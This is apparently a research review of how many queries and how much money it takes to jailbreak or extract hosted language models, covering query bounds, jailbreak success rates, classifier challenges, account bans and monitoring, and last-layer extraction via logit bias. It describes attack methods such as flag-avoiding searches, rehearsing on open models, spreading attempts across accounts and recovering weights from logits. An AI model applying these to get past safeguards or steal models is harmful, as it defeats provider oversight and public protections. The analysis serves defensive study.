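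They also prove a lower bound on the number of queries that rises with the classifier's accuracy. Let δ be the classifier's ordinary error rate and η the error rate that an attacker with full knowledge could cause. Suppose that for each input, altered or not, the chance that training produces a classifier that gets it wrong is at most Cδ. Then the attacker needs at least log2(η/(3Cδ)) queries. For example, if a classifier errs on one in a billion inputs, an attacker with full knowledge could raise this to one in two, and C is 1, the attacker needs at least 28 queries.

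### Bits leaked per query

For language models, a more natural approach is to measure how much each response tells the attacker. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, use mutual information for this. Call the attacker's target T and whatever they see in response to a query Z. The mutual information is the uncertainty about T before the response minus the average uncertainty that remains after it:

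I(Z;T) = H(T) − H(T|Z)

If T is equally likely to be yes or no, the attacker starts with one bit of uncertainty. A response that always reveals T supplies one bit, and a response unrelated to T supplies none. A response that indicates T correctly 90% of the time supplies 0.531 bits, leaving 0.469 bits of uncertainty.

Kaneko and Baldwin state that an attacker who wants to be wrong with probability at most ε must make at least log2(1/ε)/I queries, where I is the most bits that one response can leak. For ε = 0.01, the attacker would need at least 67 queries if each response leaks at most 0.1 bits, and at least 665 if each leaks at most 0.01 bits. The paper applies this bound to a hidden system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), a text that the model has been trained to forget, and the success or failure of a jailbreak.

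If the result held, a provider could estimate the leak and set a query limit below the minimum an attack needs. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the university where both researchers work, recommends this approach. It suggests that providers who show users more of a model's workings can compensate with tighter rate limits.

A simple case shows that the theorem is false. Suppose T is yes or no with equal probability, and the response reveals it exactly. Then I is 1 bit, and one query is enough to learn T with no chance of error. But the theorem gives a minimum of 6.64 queries for ε = 0.01, which means at least seven, and this minimum grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

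The theorem also fails when responses are unreliable. Suppose each response is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. An attacker who asks the same question five times and takes the majority answer is wrong in 0.86% of cases, yet the theorem's stated minimum is 13 queries (6.64/0.531, rounded up).

The mistake is in the last step of the proof, which starts from a standard result called Fano's inequality. For a yes-or-no target it gives

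H(T) − N × I ≤ H2(ε)

The left side is the least uncertainty that N responses can leave. H2(ε) is the uncertainty of an event with probability ε, which is the most that can remain if the attacker is wrong with that probability. Kaneko and Baldwin correctly observe that H2(ε) is smaller than log2(1/ε). It follows that N × I is greater than H(T) − log2(1/ε). In the example this is 1 − 6.64, which is negative, so the inequality doesn't rule out any number of queries, even zero. But they conclude that N × I is at least log2(1/ε), which drops H(T) and changes the sign of the logarithm. The version of their paper published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has the same step.

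The proof has a smaller gap when attackers adapt their queries, because it measures the leak against what the attacker knows at the start. A query that distinguishes between two of a thousand candidates reveals little at first, but a great deal once earlier answers have narrowed the field to those two. Scarlett and Cevher (2019) warn about this problem in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*. Defining I as the most that any response could reveal at any stage of the attack fixes it.

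### Minimums that do hold

With that change, Fano's inequality gives a sound bound for a secret that is equally likely to be any of K possibilities:

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log2 K − 1)/I

For about a million possibilities (K = 2^20) and ε = 0.01, the numerator is 18.8. If each response reveals at most one bit, the attacker needs at least 19 queries, close to the 20 that the counting argument gives for a one-in-a-million guess.

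The formula is more useful for long secrets. Suppose a system prompt contains 1,000 bits that an outsider cannot predict, and each response reveals at most half a bit. The formula then gives a minimum of 1,978 queries. Kaneko and Baldwin also derive this formula but simplify it to log2(1/ε)/I, which gives only 14 here. Their published version overstates the minimum for a single-bit secret and greatly understates it for a long one.

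An attacker may also settle for most of the secret. Scarlett and Cevher account for this by dividing K by the largest number of possibilities that could be close enough to a single guess. If 2^200 versions of the system prompt were close enough, the minimum number of queries would fall from 1,978 to 1,582.

For a yes-or-no target the formula gives a negative number, so Scarlett and Cevher recommend going back to the inequality behind it, which gives N ≥ (1 − H2(ε))/I. At ε = 0.01 the minimum is 0.92/I, which correctly allows for a single query when the response reveals everything. But the minimum never exceeds 1/I, however small ε is, so it doesn't count the extra queries an attacker needs to be nearly certain when responses are noisy.

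Kazemi, Pensia and Jog (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints*, give a formula that does account for this. It depends on how much the responses to expect under "yes" overlap with those to expect under "no". For each possible response, multiply its two probabilities and take the square root, then add the results to get β. If the responses are identical in both cases, β is 1, and if they never coincide, it is 0. When yes and no are equally likely and ε is at most 1/32, the number of responses needed lies between a quarter of the following quantity and the whole of it, rounded up:

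log2(1/(2ε)) / log2(1/β)

When responses are right 90% of the time, β is 0.6 and the formula gives a range of two to eight queries, while the true number is five. When the response reveals everything, β and the quantity are both zero, and one query is enough. So for noisy responses, the number of queries does grow with log2(1/ε), as Kaneko and Baldwin describe, but mutual information is the wrong divisor.

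Kazemi and colleagues also prove that, for a secret of this kind, adapting questions to earlier answers reduces the number of queries by at most a factor of about four compared with repeating the best single question.

### What exposing logits or reasoning does to the cost

Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments do not depend on their theorem. They tried to jailbreak seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three versions of OLMo 2 and two of Llama 4. On the OLMo and Llama models, they also tried to extract system prompts and recover Wikibooks articles that the models had been trained to forget. Each attack could make up to 2,000 queries.

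Two of the attack methods were adaptive. One added a string of tokens to the request and kept changing the string to make the model more likely to agree than refuse. The other had a second language model rewrite the request after each refusal. A third, non-adaptive method paraphrased the request until a version worked. Text recovery counted as successful if the output scored at least 0.8 on a standard measure of overlap with the original, and a jailbreak did if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the response as harmful.

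The adaptive attacks took about a thousand queries when attackers saw only the model's answers, about a hundred when logits were added, and a few dozen when the model's visible reasoning was added too. These figures are rounded, and the paper is inconsistent about the size of the effect. Its results section reports that showing both logits and reasoning reduced the number of queries by about a factor of ten, while its conclusion gives a factor of ten to a hundred for jailbreaks.

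The direction of the effect is plausible because logits show whether a rewording made refusal less likely, and visible reasoning can show which part of a request triggered the refusal. The evidence on reasoning is weaker for current models, because GPT-4o mini and the OLMo models reasoned only because they were prompted to think step by step, while newer models are trained to reason at length.

Kaneko and Baldwin also estimated the mutual information in each setting and compared it with the number of queries. For adaptive attacks, the two were roughly inversely proportional, so doubling the information leaked about halved the number of queries. Exact inverse proportion gives a slope of −1 on a plot with logarithmic scales, and the average slopes for the seven models were between −1.03 and −0.97. For paraphrasing, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, so the number of queries depended little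 on the information leaked.

The relationship persisted when the researchers made the models' output less random by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. This reduced the leak and raised the number of queries an attack needed. MBZUAI notes that it also makes answers more repetitive. Lowering the temperature offers no protection where customers can set it themselves.

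This inverse law has been measured, but nothing proved so far explains it for jailbreaks. The proof treats T as a fixed secret that the attacker gradually works out. Someone looking for a jailbreak has no such secret to identify, because they need only one input that works and can recognise success. If each attempt independently succeeds 1% of the time, 459 attempts bring the chance of total failure below 1%. The number of attempts needed also grows with log(1/ε), but it comes from the success rate rather than from leaked information. The large advantage of adaptive attacks also suggests that a jailbreak is unlike a hidden yes or no, although they were compared with paraphrasing, which is a crude method.

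Part of the regularity may come from how the researchers defined the leak. They estimated how much information a response carries about whether the attack succeeded, but for jailbreaks a classifier labels success from the response. If the estimate and the label use the same response, the response fully determines the label, and the mutual information equals the label's uncertainty. That uncertainty is 0.011 bits when one attempt in a thousand succeeds and 0.47 bits when one in ten does. The information rises about 41-fold while the expected number of queries falls 100-fold, so something like an inverse law would appear even if attackers ignored everything the responses revealed.

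The experiments are reasonable evidence that hiding logits and reasoning slows known adaptive attacks. But a provider cannot use the fitted line to set a safe query limit, because the line describes the attacks that Kaneko and Baldwin tried, with at most 2,000 queries each, and a better attack could need fewer queries than it predicts.

### Newer bounds, including some for defenders

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) calculates how many queries are enough for one method of inferring a model's internal dimensions. This is an upper bound on the number of queries an attacker needs. A better method might need fewer, so the result doesn't give a provider a guaranteed minimum. Separate bounds apply to learning an entire language model from its logits.

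*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) examines how much memory a defender needs to monitor attackers who split a harmful request into fragments that each look innocent. The monitor must remember earlier fragments and check whether a new one completes something dangerous. In the worst case, a monitor that never makes a mistake needs at least 2^m different memory states to keep track of m relevant fragments, which is about a million states for 20 fragments and about a trillion for 40.

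A second result assumes the monitor can test perfectly whether any set of stored fragments, together with the new prompt, is harmful. With N fragments in storage and no pattern to exploit, the monitor may have to test all 2^N combinations. Letting it use randomness and make some errors does not help much.

These worst cases are probably much harder than real monitoring. *Reflections and Fragments* points out that if adding fragments can never make a dangerous collection safe, the monitor can test everything it has stored at once. Instructions for a weapon usually have this property, since extra text does not remove them. The paper's warning about ordinary classifiers seems more relevant in practice, because a monitor can do well on typical conversations and still miss a rare combination that an attacker deliberately aims for.

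### What a proved minimum is worth

If its assumptions hold, a sound bound applies to every attacker, including one with unlimited computing power and a method nobody has thought of. Failed attacks cannot give a provider that assurance, however many there are. A bound is most useful for protecting something specific and unpredictable, such as a password or a long system prompt, where the provider can estimate both the size of the secret and the most that each response could reveal.

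These minimums are small compared with commercial rate limits, however. The lowest standard limit for Claude Fable 5.2 allows 4,000 requests a minute. At that rate, one account could make the 1,978 queries for the system prompt in about 30 seconds, and 250,000 queries in just over an hour. A provider would need much tighter limits to block an attack that used only the minimum number of queries, and those limits would also block many ordinary customers. Real attacks may need far more queries than the minimum, but the proofs do not show that they do. An attacker may run into other obstacles first, since repeated adversarial queries can lead to warnings, restricted access or suspension, as He and colleagues note.

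Głuch and Urbanke describe a general defence that adds randomness to a classifier's decisions and at most doubles its error rate. For d = 500 and changes a thousandth as large as the distance between the classes, it guarantees that an attack needs on the order of 45 queries. This is much weaker than what they hoped for, which was a defence that anyone could add to an existing classifier and that would force attackers to make a number of queries exponential in d. For d = 100, 2^100 queries would be far more than any attacker could make.

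Even an exponential bound would assume that the attacker has no outside knowledge of the particular model. System prompts often follow familiar templates, so the attacker has fewer bits to discover. An attacker who has read about a working jailbreak may need only one query to use it.

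## Jailbreaking a hosted model under query limits, flags and bans

Suppose each attempt to jailbreak a hosted model succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The chance that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)^n, so an attacker who wants a 95% chance of at least one success needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If each query independently has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding, an attacker would need 2,995 queries for a 95% chance of at least one success. At 100 queries a day per account, that would take 30 days with one account, while 100 accounts would take about seven hours.

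The success rate per query matters far more than the query limit. If each query independently has a one in ten chance of succeeding, an attacker needs 29 queries to have at least a 95% chance of one success, compared with five queries if the chance is one in two.

An attacker may also need help at many stages of a project. If one query in a thousand succeeds, an attacker who has to search afresh at each of 50 stages would make 50,000 queries on average. A universal jailbreak, which works across many requests, reduces this to one search and 50 ordinary queries. That search is harder because few prompts work so widely, but serious testing concentrates on universal jailbreaks because they can reduce the total number of queries an attacker needs.

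Real attempts are rarely independent. A model set to give its most likely answer responds to a repeated prompt in much the same way, so retrying a failed prompt achieves little. Some requests are also much harder to get answered than others. The chance of success can rise over successive attempts as the attacker learns from refusals, or fall as the provider learns from the attempts.

### What attackers achieve in 20 or 100 queries

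He and colleagues measured how success grows with the number of queries. They gave 11 published attacks the same budget of 100 queries per harmful request and counted how many requests each attack got the target model to answer. Only calls to the target counted toward the budget, including warm-up attempts and calls that ended in a refusal or a blocked response.

The best attack depended on the number of queries allowed. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, an attack called TAP used a second language model to refine the prompts and succeeded on 60.5% of 200 requests within five queries. Best-of-N, which only makes random changes to the text, succeeded on 43.5%. After 100 queries, Best-of-N had succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%.

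These figures also show that the assumption of independence can be badly wrong. If every request had the same chance of success at every attempt, 43.5% after five queries would mean a success rate of about 11% per query. Only about one request in 90,000 would then resist 100 queries, but eight of the 200 did. The attack succeeded on the easier requests early, leaving the harder ones, so extrapolating from the success rate over a few queries overstates what a larger budget will achieve.

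Simple attacks often succeeded against older and open models. Eight fixed templates, which need no second model, succeeded on an average of 91% of requests across two Llama models, two gpt-oss models and GPT-4o. ReNeLLM reached a 99% success rate with an average of 3.9 queries, though it first did much more work on the attacker's own model.

He and colleagues then tried five attacks on newer closed models, with 100 requests from another public test set and a budget of 20 queries each. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded.

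| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| Eight fixed templates | 33 | 11 | 11 |
| TAP | 50 | 12 | 43 |
| ReNeLLM | 31 | 54 | 21 |
| He and colleagues' own attack | 85 | 80 | 46 |

Their own attack combines features of the others. It used an average of 7.2 queries per request on GPT-5, 7.5 on Gemini and 14.3 on Claude, including requests on which it failed after using all 20 queries. A company would have to limit customers to a handful of queries a day to interfere with an attack this short.

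The successful answers were mostly detailed. GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave the attack's responses on the three models an average harmfulness score of 0.66 out of 1. That average includes the failures and is still close to the average success rate of 70%. But the companies have since released stronger models than the three tested, and the requests covered general kinds of harm instead of concentrating on the few subjects that companies guard most heavily. The query counts also leave out the work of designing an attack, which is most of the work for a fixed template.

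### Rehearsing on an open model

An attacker can save queries by doing most of the trial and error on a downloaded model, where the hosted model's provider can't see failed attempts and the attacker can measure how close each prompt came to working. This helps only if the downloaded model and the hosted target refuse for similar reasons.

Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* that models largely refuse the same prompts. They ranked prompts by how strongly each of several open models inclined towards refusal, and the rankings for most pairs of models correlated at close to 0.9. They also found that a small part of a prompt usually triggers the refusal. An attacker can use an open model to study which prompts are likely to be refused and which parts trigger the refusal, then send only promising prompts to the hosted model.

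With this kind of preparation, Chen and colleagues succeeded on 84% of requests to GPT-4o within 25 queries. In their tests, the attack needed over 70% fewer queries than earlier methods to reach a 90% success rate. Preparing on a different open model changed the success rate by at most three percentage points. The correlations compare only open models, because calculating them requires internal activations, but the GPT-4o result suggests that closed models share the pattern.

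GPT-4o dates from 2024, and attacks seem to transfer less well to current systems. Fixed templates give a fairly clean test of transfer because nobody adapts them to the target. The eight templates that He and colleagues used succeeded on 86% of requests to gpt-oss-20b and 76% to gpt-oss-120b, but on 33% to GPT-5 and 11% to the Gemini and Claude models. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* reports a similar pattern in a bounty platform's catalogue of known jailbreaks, of which 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 11 on the later Claude Fable 5. This is a large improvement, although an attacker needs only one jailbreak that works. The Fable 5 count is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to the model before testing was complete.

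Classifiers probably account for part of the decline. Attackers can practise against refusal training on an open model because different companies do this training in similar ways, but they have no copy of the separate classifier that a company runs around its hosted model. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 known jailbreaks on Anthropic's deployed classifier, using 25 harmful biology prompts. Most of the jailbreaks got almost nothing past it. Some that hid the request in a complex code got past it more than half the time, but they also lowered the model's performance on ordinary test questions by about a third.

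Earlier researchers called this loss the jailbreak tax. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found that it shrinks as models improve, so providers can rely on it less to make jailbroken answers useless. Averaged over the jailbreaks and five sets of science questions, the loss was 33.1% of performance for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning setting. The researchers tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best, as a determined attacker would.

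The performance loss from jailbreaking was larger on questions that required more reasoning, at 22% on the most demanding set and 12% on the least. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a selection of jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 trained without refusals by 40% on average. So a jailbreak may still degrade a model's work on long tasks, but a provider cannot rely on it to degrade a strong model's factual answers.

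### Human effort against dedicated classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers, one that checks what users send and one that checks what the model returns. Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had Claude generate many examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them. It then invited outsiders to attack a prototype. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody found one, but the prototype also refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

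A later version refused only slightly more harmless questions than Claude alone and needed 24% more compute. Anthropic tested it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, of which 86% worked without the classifiers and 4.4% worked with them. If attempts were independent, an attacker drawing prompts at random from this collection would need two for a 95% chance of success without the classifiers. With the classifiers, the attacker would need 67, or only one if they already knew which prompts worked.

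In February 2025, Anthropic opened a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats, an average of roughly 11 hours and 900 chats each. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants had them by the end. Anthropic judged one participant's jailbreak universal and another's borderline.

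The 3,700 hours include the time of everyone who failed, so they don't measure the work needed to find one universal jailbreak. The winning team took at most a week. But an attacker of average skill could not expect to match the best of 339 participants, many of whom presumably took part because they were good at jailbreaking.

The conditions mostly favoured the attackers. An automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix the weakness those users had found. The deadline worked against the attackers, since all four successes came in the last two days and more might have followed.

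*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a successor that Anthropic has since tested. The system runs a lightweight classifier on all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more compute. In over 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. The system refused only 0.05% of queries in ordinary use.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests safeguards for several companies and records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In December 2025 it compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The experts needed ten minutes to jailbreak the older model, because an attack that was already public worked on it. They needed more than seven hours and a new attack for the newer one. UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. But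 by then it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and the jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

Progress has been very uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, described one model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and ten minutes on other kinds of harm. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours to break. According to the talk's summary, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

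Davies attributes the improvement to money and effort spent on defences, since more capable models are only slightly harder to break. UK AISI found in an attack competition that capability explained about a tenth of the variation in robustness. A company can therefore protect biology well but leave other subjects exposed, depending on where it puts its classifiers.

In 2026, experts could still find jailbreaks within hours. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), UK AISI took six hours in April to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request in the test, including agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify the final version. CNAS also reports that UK AISI needed hours to find a jailbreak for single exchanges with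 Claude Fable 5 and days to extend it to longer agentic work.

These times do not form a clean trend. The seven hours in 2025 concerned biology and the six hours in 2026 concerned hacking, which is harder to guard because so many legitimate requests resemble harmful ones. Davies, who calls time "a pretty rough metric", also reports that the testers have answered each advance in defence with more sophisticated attacks. At an assumed $200 an hour, seven hours of an expert's work would cost only $1,400, so a shortage of people with the skill probably protects these systems more than the expense does.

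### Why a flagged query costs more

Hours and query counts both leave out the risk that the provider will notice. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argued that researchers had been counting the wrong thing. They studied attacks on image filters, such as those that keep pornography off social networks. A user can upload holiday photos all day at almost no cost, but an upload that the filter flags as forbidden may lead to restrictions or a ban. They therefore proposed measuring an attack by

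cost = total queries × c₀ + flagged queries × c_f

where c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_f is the much larger extra cost of a flag. Under this measure, an attacker may do better by making more queries if fewer of them raise a flag.

Existing attacks were not designed to avoid flags. Debenedetti and colleagues examined five of them and found that between 50% and 84% of the queries would have raised one. Many of these attacks have to find how far an image can be altered before the filter rejects it. The quickest way is to test the midpoint of the range, discard half the range and repeat, but the filter flags about half of those tests.

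The researchers compare the problem to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With 1,000 possible positions for the boundary, repeated halving takes about ten queries and raises about five flags. Moving one step at a time from the acceptable end raises only one flag but may take 1,000 queries. A compromise is to take large steps until the first flag, then small steps within the last interval, which takes at most about 63 queries and raises two flags.

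The best method depends on how many extra queries the attacker is willing to make to avoid one flag. On these figures, the compromise beats halving if that number is above about 18, since it avoids three flags with 53 extra queries. Moving one step at a time avoids one more flag but takes up to 937 further queries, so it is best only if the attacker would make over 900 queries to avoid a flag. All three methods give the attacker the same information, about ten bits, and differ only in how many queries and flags they use.

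Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt several attacks on this principle and reduced the number of flags by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but the increase in unflagged queries varied enormously. One attack raised less than half as many flags as before but made 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged queries. It also worked on a commercial detector of explicit images, where it needed 79 flagged queries instead of 172. Another attack cut flags by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 and made 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries, which would make sense only if a flag were roughly a thousand times as bad for the attacker as an ordinary query.

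That extreme case shows the weakness of counting only flagged queries. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) illustrates this with the social network X, which allows 2,400 posts a day and, according to the paper, suspends a user after five to ten violations. With a limit of ten violations, an ordinary attack that is flagged half the time would lose its account after about 20 posts. An attack with a million unflagged queries and 100 flagged ones would lose only ten accounts to suspension, but the unflagged queries would require about 400 accounts if the attacker opened a new one each time they reached the daily limit. The attacker could instead wait for the limit to reset, which would make the attack slower.

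Salmani and colleagues designed a search that adjusts to how much a flag counts against the attacker relative to an ordinary query. If a flag counts three times as much, the search tests a point a quarter of the way from the acceptable end, not the midpoint. The more a flag counts, the closer the test point is to the acceptable end. When a flag counts a thousand times as much, simple halving has a weighted query total about 2.5 times as high as this method's. The researchers also changed how attacks choose the direction in which to alter an image. Together, the changes lowered the weighted total by up to 40% in some settings.

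The savings may not carry over to language models, because an image can be changed by tiny amounts in any direction, whereas replacing one word can change the meaning of a sentence. The argument for giving flagged queries more weight does carry over. He and colleagues count every query equally, so an attack that is flagged at every attempt looks as efficient in their results as one that uses the same number of queries and is never flagged.

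### The bill for a long search

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that automated search had beaten two companies' production classifiers, using accounts exempt from bans. The search took 660,000 queries and cost $330 in one case, and took 800,000 queries and cost $210 in the other. The paper recommended that providers monitor queries in batches.

Bans could raise an attacker's costs far above the query fees. Suppose a search takes 600,000 queries and half of them raise a flag. If the provider bans an account after 20 flags, each account lasts 40 queries on average and the attacker needs 15,000 accounts. At an assumed $5 each, the accounts cost $75,000, while the queries cost a few hundred dollars. Opening that many accounts without attracting attention would also be a large task.

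The total cost depends heavily on the assumed account price and ban threshold. Identity checks that raised the price of an account to $50 would bring the total to $750,000, while a ban after 1,000 flags would reduce it to $1,500. How quickly the provider enforces a ban matters as much as the threshold. If an account can send 100 queries a minute and the provider takes an hour to act, the account makes 6,000 queries before it closes. The attacker then needs only 100 accounts, for $500, however low the threshold is.

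If accounts are banned immediately after 20 flags, each flag costs the attacker 25 cents, a twentieth of the price of an account. If the fees come to $300, an ordinary query costs a twentieth of a cent, so a flag costs 500 times as much. The results on image filters give a rough idea of what a more careful attacker could save at that ratio. Dividing the flags by 2.1 and multiplying the unflagged queries by 3.4 would lower the total to about $36,000. The attack that multiplied unflagged queries at least 350-fold would raise the total to about $94,000 even in the most favourable case, because the added fees would exceed the savings on accounts.

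Bans hinder short attacks much less than long ones. If all 2,995 queries in the calculation for a one-in-a-thousand jailbreak raised a flag, the attacker would go through 150 accounts, costing $750. An attack that averages seven queries would usually finish on its first account, before reaching the ban threshold. A provider could catch it by banning users after two or three flags, but that would also ban some customers who were flagged by mistake or who broke the rules out of curiosity or carelessness.

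Mistaken flags limit how strict a provider can be. Suppose a classifier flags 0.05% of ordinary queries, the refusal rate *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports for real traffic. A customer would then collect 20 flags in about 40,000 queries. A company with thousands of users behind one account could reach that in a day, and no provider wants to close such an account automatically.

Measuring the share of queries that are flagged works better than counting flags. In the example, half of the attacker's queries are flagged, a thousand times the ordinary rate of 0.05%. The attacker could add harmless queries to bring the share down to that rate, but with 300,000 flags this would take 600 million queries in total and cost about $300,000 at the same price per query. This is one of the few points where ordinary usage fees become a serious obstacle to jailbreaking.

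### Monitoring across queries and accounts

A classifier that judges each exchange separately doesn't take earlier failed attempts into account, so an attacker can send 10,000 slightly different requests and the last is tested the same way as the first. Batch monitoring examines many exchanges together, so it can detect one user repeatedly rewording a forbidden request, or a hundred new accounts sending variants of the same text. If the provider can link those accounts, it can close them all at once, and the attacker can no longer stay below the threshold for detection by dividing a search among them.

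Detecting suspicious patterns across queries most hinders attackers who search by trial and error, because their repeated attempts produce such a pattern. Spreading a harmful project over requests that each look innocent produces a weaker pattern. Attackers can also make the pattern harder to detect by varying the wording and timing of their queries, though this makes the attack somewhat less efficient.

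Companies have begun to make a user's record affect later answers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes stricter treatment for accounts the company considers higher risk, along with safeguards that take more account of a user's other conversations. According to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI has also trained the model so that its behaviour can change for users flagged as potentially high risk. The model is also harder for everyone to jailbreak. On OpenAI's jailbreak tests for hacking requests, it refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

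Such treatment could slow an attacker without a ban. Suppose an account starts with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per query, and after 20 flags the provider's stricter settings reduce this to one in ten thousand. Over 2,995 queries on that account, the attacker's chance of success would be 27% instead of 95%. Without a ban to prompt them to open another account, the attacker may not realise their chances have fallen and may waste weeks of queries.

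Anthropic uses a different kind of partial response. When its classifiers detect a hacking request to Fable 5, the system falls back to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, as Anthropic explained in June 2026. A flagged user may still get help but loses the abilities that made Fable 5 worth attacking. Mistakes also do less harm to legitimate customers, who get a weaker answer instead of none, so Anthropic can set the classifiers more cautiously. CNAS notes that Anthropic did so, knowing that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests.

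All these measures depend on a record of suspicious behaviour. An attacker who buys a working jailbreak, or perfects one on an open model, may get an answer on the first query without raising a flag. The provider can then find the attack only by reviewing exchanges that its classifiers passed as harmless, or by hearing about it from someone else.

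## Recovering a hosted model's parameters from its answers

A jailbreak gets useful answers out of a hosted model but doesn't give the attacker a copy of it. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to judge such a copy, accuracy and fidelity. A copy is accurate if it performs as well as the original on some kind of task, such as labelling photographs, and faithful if it gives nearly the same output as the original for every possible input.

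Before 2024, researchers had reconstructed whole networks from their answers, but only small ones of a simple type. Their methods changed the input by tiny amounts and measured how the output changed. An attacker querying a language model cannot change a word by a tiny amount. Language models are also far larger, round off their outputs and contain components that those methods cannot handle.

Carlini and colleagues were the first to extract precise parameters from language models in commercial use. They recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, through the ordinary API for under $20.

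### Why the answers reveal the last layer

A language model passes a prompt p through many layers and ends up with a list of h numbers, written g(p). The number h is the model's width. The last layer is a matrix W that converts those h numbers into one logit for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary, so it has l rows and h columns:

logits = W · g(p)

The width is much smaller than the vocabulary. The Llama models of 2023, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192. Every list of logits is a combination of the h columns of W, so the model cannot produce most conceivable lists.

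Suppose a toy model has three tokens and a width of 1, and W is the single column (1, 2, 3). A prompt with g(p) = 2 produces the logits (2, 4, 6), and a prompt with g(p) = −1 produces (−1, −2, −3). All the model's answers lie on one line in three-dimensional space. An attacker who sees these two answers can tell that the width is 1, because one is a multiple of the other. They also learn W except for its scale, because W = (2, 4, 6), with g(p) equal to 1 and −0.5, would produce the same answers.

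The same reasoning works for a width of 2,048, which is babbage's. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the attacker collects all the logits for 2,100 random prompts. The first 2,048 lists will normally be independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. Every later list is a combination of those 2,048. If the attacker puts the lists side by side in a matrix Q, with 50,000 rows and 2,100 columns, then

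Q = W · H

where the columns of H are the values of g(p) for the 2,100 prompts. The rank of a matrix is its number of independent columns. Q cannot have a higher rank than W, so its rank is 2,048, and this reveals the width.

Rounding errors make real answers slightly inconsistent, so the attacker cannot just count independent columns. They can use a singular value decomposition instead, which rewrites the matrix as

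Q = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of U are perpendicular directions, and the singular values in Σ measure how far the answers spread along each one. Directions that come only from rounding have tiny singular values. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues saw the values drop sharply after the 2,047th. Their estimates of width were off by at most one for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 directions at its normal precision.

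The decomposition also reveals the layer up to an unknown h × h matrix G, since UΣ equals W · G. In the example, G contains about 4.2 million numbers, compared with 102 million in W. More queries cannot remove this uncertainty completely, because if the earlier layers produced S · g(p) instead of g(p), for a suitable matrix S, and the last layer were W · S⁻¹, every answer would stay the same. After allowing for G, the recovered weights of ada and babbage differed from the real ones by 0.0005 and 0.0007 on average, whereas random weights would typically be off by about 0.02.

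### What the extraction cost

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned the full list of logits. OpenAI returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers discourage or encourage particular tokens by adding a number of their choice, called a logit bias, to those tokens' logits. An attacker can use logit bias to push any token into the top five, read its log-probability and correct for the bias. The researchers' best method using this approach recovered four logits per query.

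At that rate, the 105 million logits in the example take about 26 million queries. Finding only the model's width takes about 1.1 million queries, because the attacker needs logits for only 2,100 tokens in the vocabulary. The table gives the costs for the five OpenAI models in the experiment.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
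| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

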